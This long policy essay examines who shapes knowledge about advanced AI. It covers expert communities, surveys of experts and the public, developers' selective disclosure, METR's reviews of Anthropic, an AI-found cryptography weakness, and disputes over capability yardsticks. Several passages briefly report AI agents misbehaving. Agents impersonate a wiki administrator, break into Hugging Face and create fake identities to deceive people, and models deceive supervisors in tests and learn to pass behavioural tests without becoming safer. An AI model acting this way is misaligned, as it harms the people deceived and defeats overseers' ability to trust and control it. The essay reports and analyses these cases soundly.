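| Economists | The effects depend on which tasks AI can do and how quickly firms adopt it | Economic models, and data on jobs and productivity | Universities, public funds, some developers | Finance ministries, central banks and companies |
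| Government testing institutes | Governments need their own measurements of what models can do | Controlled tests, including of unreleased models | Taxpayers | Ministers, security agencies and developers |
| Developers' own staff | AI will advance very quickly, and those who build it are well placed to make it safe | Internal tests and daily use of the newest models | Developers | Executives, investors and officials |

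The rows overlap, and people move between them. Safety researchers probably come closest to Haas's definition, because many share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy project. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) gives a strong version of their view, that all other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, runs Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Other safety researchers work for the companies he wants to restrain, so the community is less united on policy than on the danger.

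Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton gave the second community its name in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate stages, and that the last usually takes decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because they had to be redesigned around it. The main weakness of the comparison is that AI, unlike electricity, increasingly does research and helps firms adopt AI.

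These two communities disagree partly about what should count as evidence. Safety researchers often test models in artificial situations, for example by giving a model a goal that conflicts with its instructions and seeing whether it deceives its supervisors. Critics reply that contrived tests are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. But if safety researchers are right about the danger, evidence from ordinary use might not appear until a disaster happens.

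Researchers who study the present harms of AI have the most concrete evidence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A company can check such a result and correct its product. Some of these researchers think that talk of extinction distracts officials and flatters developers by exaggerating what their products can do. Present harms and extinction risk compete for attention, but they need not conflict in policy, since both are reasons for independent testing and legal liability.

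The Forecasting Research Institute makes forecasts by asking many people for probabilities, while the AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, builds models. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its original model used measurements of the coding tasks AI can complete to predict when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

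Economists also disagree widely, and AI developers increasingly employ them. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports three scenarios from Anthropic. AI would make the US economy larger by January 2030 than it would otherwise have been, by about 2% in the modest scenario, 8% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one. A finance ministry could plan for a 2% gain without changing much, but not for a 32% gain.

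### How much do experts disagree with each other and with the public?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

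The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the typical expert gave AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, but news reports could easily shorten the result to "experts expect AGI in 2050". Experts also gave a 25% chance, on the original assumption, that AGI would arrive by 2039. An official who prepared only for the median date would be ignoring a substantial chance of having ten years less.

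The panel may have been too cautious. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. Both results came early, though neither contradicts the forecasts outright.

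Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between individuals and half from each person's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of company leaders' predictions. So if a developer's chief executive tells a minister that superintelligence is imminent, that is not the typical expert view, though it might still be right.

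Even forecasters dispute what the forecasts mean. In February, the institute published a survey about when AI would outperform superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the survey's summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), rejecting the word "bullish" and arguing that the full report is much more nuanced. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead, but few officials would read enough of a long report to check who was right.

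The institute's spring survey also asked how AI would affect Americans over the next 20 years.

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The gap looks much bigger in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2024, 56% of the experts Pew surveyed expected a positive effect over 20 years, almost the same share as in the institute's survey, but only 17% of the public did. Differences in the samples and answer options probably explain much of the change from 17% to 42%, so it isn't good evidence that Americans have warmed to AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports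 a score of 41.8 out of 100 on an index of AI sentiment in October, which means negative views outweighed positive ones. People expected faster growth but fewer jobs.

Pew recruited its 1,013 experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so most of them had chosen to work on AI. Among them, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. A government that assembled a different panel of experts could therefore get quite different advice. Experts and the public agreed on some things, including a worry that regulation would be too lax.

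### Why developers' staff expect so much

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think AI could by then do at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of US workers think the same about theirs.

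Staff and the public reason similarly about jobs. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that the two groups have similar views of AI's current abilities. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about how much time AI saves explained the largest part of the difference.

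Staff may have seen more of what AI can do. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic work six times as many hours as its human employees. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and many staff own shares that would gain value if progress were rapid. Much of their work is programming, which AI does unusually well, so their experience may not apply to nursing or plumbing. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

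### Whom does the public trust?

In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked almost 52,000 Americans whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts came first, at 43%. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and AI companies got 15%, the lowest of any institution tested. Anthropic would not have wanted this result, which makes it more credible.

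But "independent experts" is a flattering label, and people may have pictured experts they already agree with. The respondents' worries do not closely match any one community's. Job loss worried 64% of them and misinformation 52%, and they mentioned criminal use and surveillance more often than AI "going rogue". Still, Pew's Eileen Yam said in an interview with Wiblin that the public fears AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Americans seem to share safety researchers' unease about control but to rank it lower.

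Trust also varies between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes people in Southeast Asia as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Experts who persuade a ministry in Southeast Asia may therefore also reach the public through it. In the United States, an official endorsement could even make experts less credible.

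### What have governments taken from the experts?

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared account of the risks. Governments commissioned it after a November 2023 summit in Britain, and about 100 experts from many countries wrote the first full edition under Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who now works on the technology's dangers. It came out in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign that summit's declaration.

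The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. The UN's scientific panel on AI works similarly. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear (United Nations, 2026). A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai stresses that the panel's job is to record where scientists agree and disagree, not to prescribe solutions.

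This restraint helps governments with different interests accept the same document, but it also lets them accept it without doing anything. Because Bengio has a role in both bodies, their agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than agreement between two unconnected panels would be.

Experts have had a more direct effect on the EU's code of practice for developers. Bengio was one of the independent chairs who drafted it, and it includes instructions for companies to assess risks such as loss of control. Haas described this kind of institutional influence, in which experts write the procedures that others have to follow.

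China is a harder case. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). 青原 writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), repeats the warning.

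The language closely resembles that of safety researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and prominent Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with Bengio and others about losing control of AI. The idea seems likely to have reached the party through such contacts, but the essay does not credit anyone.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. A government can use an epistemic community's words to argue for what it already wanted, and most of the essay supports positions China already held. It criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and praises the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in Shanghai.

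The essay also came too late to explain some of China's policies. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers who had already been preparing for some of these risks, and the planning agency promised safety standards two weeks before the essay appeared. The essay may therefore reflect a change in official thinking more than it caused one. It could still matter, because Chinese officials and scientists who want to study loss of control can now cite the party's own journal.

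To tell whether a phrase has changed policy, one can ask whether any official has gained a duty, a budget or a power. The Mediterranean agreement of 1980 passes this test. The *Qiushi* essay does not yet, but it would if, for example, China required developers to test for loss of control before releasing a model. Governments can also drop a word without ending the work it described. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, but the institutes went on testing models.

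### Can experts depend on developers and still be independent?

Many experts on AI get money, jobs or access to models from the companies they study. In a 2021 paper, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies to the tobacco industry. They found that, at four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, but researchers may choose questions that their funders are comfortable with.

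Dependence can also be hard to see from outside. The research institute Epoch AI built a difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only in December 2024, when the company announced a record score on the test.

Financial ties to an employer create a different pressure. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Few people would take that risk, so former staff had probably voiced less criticism than they could have.

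In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. This gap is consistent with employment making people more favourable to companies. But people who distrust companies are also less likely to work for them, and company employees may know more about what companies do.

The best argument for trusting experts who depend on developers for access is that much of their expertise would not exist without it. Someone who has never used an unreleased model can say little about what it does, and the British institute can test such models only because developers agree to it. Two academic economists, Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, helped to write the study of Anthropic's staff, which an outsider could not have run without the company's cooperation. The Mediterranean scientists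 depended on governments for their laboratories, but still told those governments that their countries' own factories and sewers were the source of the pollution.

Evaluators with access can therefore still be independent, depending on the terms. An evaluator that can publish without the developer's approval and has other sources of income can be much more independent than one that would have to close if the developer withdrew. Publishing the terms would let readers judge an evaluator's independence for themselves.

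The tobacco comparison is misleading in one way, because cigarette companies gained only by making their product seem safer, whereas an AI developer might also gain by making its product seem more dangerous. Playing down harms helps it avoid regulation, but describing a model as dangerously powerful can attract investors and build support for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warnings about losing control seriously, but not use them as cover for entrenching American developers or escalating rivalry with China. Researchers with no stake in any developer are especially valuable for checking such warnings.

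### Journalists and Wikipedia editors

Most people learn about a scientific panel's report from a journalist's account, or from an AI answer based on that account, rather than by reading the report. Journalists and Wikipedia editors share standards of evidence but no theory of AI or policy project, so they are not epistemic communities in Haas's sense. They do, however, decide which experts are mentioned in a great deal of the text used to train AI models.

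Wikipedia has more influence on models than its size suggests. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the average Wikipedia page about eight times as often as on the average page from its much larger collection of web text. Developers now disclose much less about their training data, but they still have good reason to favour text that is carefully sourced and free to use. Favouring such text may partly offset the volume of state-coordinated media in collections such as the one Waight and colleagues searched.

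Only about 40,000 people make five or more edits a month to the English Wikipedia. They have to support claims with reliable published sources, and they maintain a public list of which outlets qualify. In 2017 they decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable. A community that wants its view of AI in the encyclopedia therefore has to get it into respected newspapers or journals first, which favours researchers with university posts and good press contacts. Anyone can read the editors' arguments and challenge the result, whereas developers usually make decisions about post-training in private.

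Both groups are becoming more dependent on developers. Some newspapers license their articles to OpenAI while reporting on it, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia sells companies such as Microsoft and Meta faster access to its text. Licensing brings in money but does not replace readers. The foundation reported in 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and partly blamed AI answers. Since volunteers usually start out as readers, chatbots may gradually reduce the number of people who write and check the articles that chatbots rely on.

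## Who decides what is known about advanced AI itself?

A journalist or Wikipedia editor who writes about a new AI model depends heavily on what its developer chooses to publish. Developers are the first to see their unreleased models, how their staff use them, and most of what goes wrong. Governments are usually the next to learn about these things, because developers brief officials in private, and the officials may then ask that the information stay private. Independent experts can correct both, but only when someone has let them see the evidence.

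### What developers see first

The speed of AI research affects how soon advanced AI might arrive, and outsiders find it hard to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it made an important milestone sound further away than it was by the company's own figures.

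METR could make this comparison because Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with staff from August to October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

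Developers can also know about accidents long before anyone else does. In one case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. They were impersonating one of its administrators by 26 May, but the public heard about it only in early September. According to Techdirt, OpenAI had apparently known for months. Anyone who wrote a law or a newspaper article about AI agents that summer lacked this information. Later in September, METR's president raised a similar concern in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), telling a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have actually behaved.

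### How everyone else finds out

Outsiders learn about unreleased models and accidents in several ways, and in most of them the developer has some control over how much gets out.

| Route | What outsiders can learn | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Test results and the developer's view of the risks | The developer, except where a law requires publication |
| Outside evaluators | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims | The developer, by refusing access or redacting the results |
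| Government tests | What unreleased models can do | The developer, if tests are voluntary, and the government, by keeping results secret |
| Whistleblowers | What staff think the company is hiding | The developer, through contracts and the threat of dismissal |
| Leaks | Internal documents and disputes | Nobody completely, though companies and governments can hunt for the source |
| Lawsuits and subpoenas | Documents the developer would not release | Judges, and the majority in a legislature |

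A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. The developer chooses most of the tests and writes the conclusions, so a system card is most useful when someone else can check it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far such checks can go. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

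These terms let Anthropic limit what METR showed the public, but they did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed survey.

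Outside access can also change what people believe about an accident. In August METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the investigation showed things were much worse than the first announcements had implied. They campaign against building superhuman AI, so they had reason to stress this, but without METR's access the first announcements might have remained the standard account.

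Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify or disprove. A model may also have learned to do well on a test of its behaviour without becoming any safer, so even an auditor with good access can confirm that a company ran its tests properly and still not know whether the model is safe.

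A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives whistleblower protection to staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. It also requires the companies to report serious safety incidents to the state, but those reports are exempt from public records requests.

Congress could demand more than any evaluator can. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Senators could then read the evidence without Anthropic's rivals seeing it, as long as no senator leaked it.

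### The cryptography case

Within a week in November and December 2026, developers, experts and the US government all told the public about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. It relies on problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of those in use today, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements known as post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, hide secrets in high-dimensional grids called lattices.

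AI developers had published research on cryptography before. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic risked little by publishing them.

On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results about lattices that an internal Claude model had found. It published four papers on 30 November, after days of online rumours about a "bombshell" in encryption. One paper contained a new attack and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The cryptographers, by then part of a new 21-member panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their assessment the same day.

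CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack was important in theory but harmless in practice. The attack needs a quantum computer, and on some lattice problems its running time is *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice. For very large *n*, this is much faster than any previously known attack. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components. Against the smallest versions of these standards, the attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical.

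The panel therefore advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. It also expected someone to improve the attack soon, and urged NIST to approve alternatives based on different mathematics. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic had conceded that the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use. On 3 December NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

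By then the government was more worried about other, unpublished findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing these findings with the Trump administration since the summer. The companies had not broken everyday encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal bodies warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture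 Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both may have been accurate, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had no way to tell how worried to be.

The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the request came before the online rumours started. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. It is unclear whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has since disputed these reports and denied that it is slowing AI.

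The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This is a strong argument against relying on a long pause, but a weaker one against a short pause, which could give banks and governments time to replace vulnerable systems before anyone else finds the same flaws.

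On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that cited Goldwasser and announced no pause. They said that each had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

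### What each of them added

Anthropic decided when the public would hear about the lattice results and which experts would see them first. The panel then gave journalists an independent reason to stay calm, and *The Record* ran the headline *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Without the panel, reporters would have had to rely on online rumours or Anthropic's own account. Anthropic also published the papers and computer-checked proofs, so other cryptographers could check the panel's work.

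No outside panel has published an assessment of the December findings. After discussing with each other what to reveal, the government presented the findings as urgent and the developers presented them as manageable. There is some indirect evidence that the companies meant what they said. Both have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and consistent with a threat that is serious but not immediate.

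Some investors seem to have tried to guess what the joint statement left out. It did not mention the kind of mathematics that Bitcoin's signatures depend on. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the statement, but had fallen back by mid-afternoon. Prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about what anyone believed.

### Tests that the government keeps secret

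VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it. He doesn't name his sources, so his account is hard to check.

The early-access rules of June 2026 were supposed to rest on a published order and voluntary cooperation. But as of early November, Trump administration officials were refusing to release information about how the testing framework works, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore do not know which models failed, what the tests measured or what the developers had to change. When a model is released, the public cannot tell whether the government found it safe or merely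 did not object.

VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models for dangerous abilities. If so, that is a good reason to involve it, but an agency that classifies most of its work will probably classify test results too. Government testing can be more open. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account, quoted by Techdirt, of a test in which AI agents created fake human identities and used them to deceive people.

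### Who picks the yardstick?

Developers also influence which measurements other people use to judge danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety limits. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of unseen text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

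Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. On OpenAI's test, this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when the company's models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Few officials would guess that such a small change separates an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics, so they would need someone to tell them which values indicate dangerous capabilities.

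Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the measure on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. However, Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that they do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that each developer would measure its models on its own private code.

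Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. His main objection is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good results. The table shows some of his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported by The Rupture Brief, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and by Lorica in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

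| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, while a limit on Anthropic's score would have stopped o3 first. So anyone who accepted one company's measure would disagree with the other company about which model needed more caution.

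Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily worsen its model's loss without making the model any weaker, for example by changing how it trains. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises at that stage contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities once all its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

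His objections are persuasive, but the alternative also has problems. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, and outsiders cannot recalculate it for unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of METR's best evidence on the acceleration of AI research, which is Kaplan's third measure. It is hard to tell which company either yardstick would favour, because each company measured loss on its own code and the two scales cannot be compared.

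Researchers without access to either company can still test some of these claims on open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also holds for the leading developers, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this would necessarily hold, especially if the limit gave companies a reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

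The dispute did get both companies to publish their scores. OpenAI went first, even though its scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. On 30 November, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called on Anthropic to do the same. Kaplan did so four days later, explaining that he was responding in kind to Pachocki. Rivalry usually gives developers a reason to keep secrets, but a company that wants to look responsible may not want its main rival to seem more open.

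### Lobbying and campaign money

Developers also try to shape the laws that determine what they must disclose and when a government can act on those disclosures. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

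The court requirement would make the developers' information advantage more important. Much of the evidence that a model is dangerous would be on the developer's computers, so officials might be unable to prove their case without its help. But the requirement would also make it harder for a government to block a model for political reasons and call it a safety measure. If evaluators did not need licences, a developer could hire a lenient one, but a licensing requirement could let a hostile government exclude critical evaluators.

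The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After the leak, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Lobbyists usually circulate drafts privately, but the leak let critics respond while the company could still change the text.

The AI industry seems to have gained less from its election spending than it hoped. The campaign group Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and opposed candidates who wanted strict state rules on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so this was partly a contest between developers. The AI policy publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterms, while groups that favour AI safety did well. It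 judged that AI as an issue decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

These results show that a large budget does not guarantee friendly politicians. They are weaker evidence about what people believe, because the Democrats won both houses by wide margins and many candidates would have won or lost regardless of campaign spending on AI. Campaign groups also often advertise about whatever subject will hurt an opponent, which may not change views on AI. Even before most of this money was spent, surveys found that few Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, so the industry's groups did not start from a strong position.

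### When is secrecy worth its cost?

Secrecy has obvious benefits in the cryptography case. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods now, criminals and foreign governments could try to build on them before banks and hospitals had replaced their systems. Even naming an affected algorithm would show attackers where to look. Most organisations can respond sensibly without these details, because they should move to post-quantum standards whichever older algorithm is weak. But without them, an organisation that cannot replace everything at once has to guess what to replace first.

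The case for secrecy is weaker when people disagree about what to do. If AI is doubling the speed of AI research, some would slow development, others would spend more on safety research, and others would see a reason to race ahead of China. Voters and legislators cannot choose well among these responses without knowing how strong the evidence is. Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting that evidence, because details that sped up its competitors could make a dangerous race worse. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

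Secrecy also makes it harder to develop good standards. Cotra argues that a field cannot develop them if it has to rely on opaque judgement, because other researchers need to see the reasoning to find its mistakes. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she discusses a much more radical plan from the AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree that anything one AI researcher can see, everyone can see, and would then discuss which research to ban. This would largely remove the developers' information advantage, but it would also give both governments any code-breaking method as soon as someone discovered it.

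A more modest approach is to keep methods secret but let independent experts examine them and publish a verdict. METR did this for Anthropic's research, and CIRG could do it for the unpublished weaknesses if the developers and the government agreed. CIRG has also asked developers to reveal which systems their models tried and failed to break, and how much effort went into the attempts. Such a list would help anyone choosing a replacement. It could also help attackers by showing them what to avoid, though much less than a working method would.

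The joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods. There will be less reason to withhold them once most organisations have replaced the vulnerable systems, but some reason will remain because spies may have stored old encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Until outside cryptographers can examine the findings, the public has only assurances from two companies and a government that the threat was never immediate.

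## How would the balance between these actors change as AI advances?

As AI advances, influence over beliefs will probably shift towards whoever controls the most capable models and the computers that run them. It is much less clear who that will be. There are early signs of three possibilities: a few companies could pull ahead with models they never release, governments could take close control of those companies, or good models could spread so widely that nobody controls them.

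### What the actors need from one another

Developers have the models and the computing power. Governments have legal power and secret information, such as which foreign spies are trying to steal a model. Epistemic communities have credibility, which the others cannot easily produce, because few people take a company's word that its model is safe. Each group therefore has reasons to trade with the others. Anthropic gave METR internal evidence, and in return METR published an assessment that was more credible than Anthropic's own. Anthropic has also placed software engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations, according to *The Cairo Review*.

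These trades make the actors depend on each other. An evaluator that criticises a developer too harshly may lose its access, and a ministry that does most of its drafting with one company's model may find it hard to switch. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, point out that a government that buys a model also gets the developer's values. They contrast this with losing access to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, which a country would recognise as coercion. A finance ministry may never notice that its model treats some tax policies as more reasonable than others. Ministries can change a model's defaults, so the risk is greatest for governments that lack the staff to do it.

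Dependence on AI could also make governments care less what their citizens think. States listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service, and states that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect a similar loss of accountability if AI does much of the work that citizens do now. Voters' beliefs would then have less influence on government decisions, however well informed they were.

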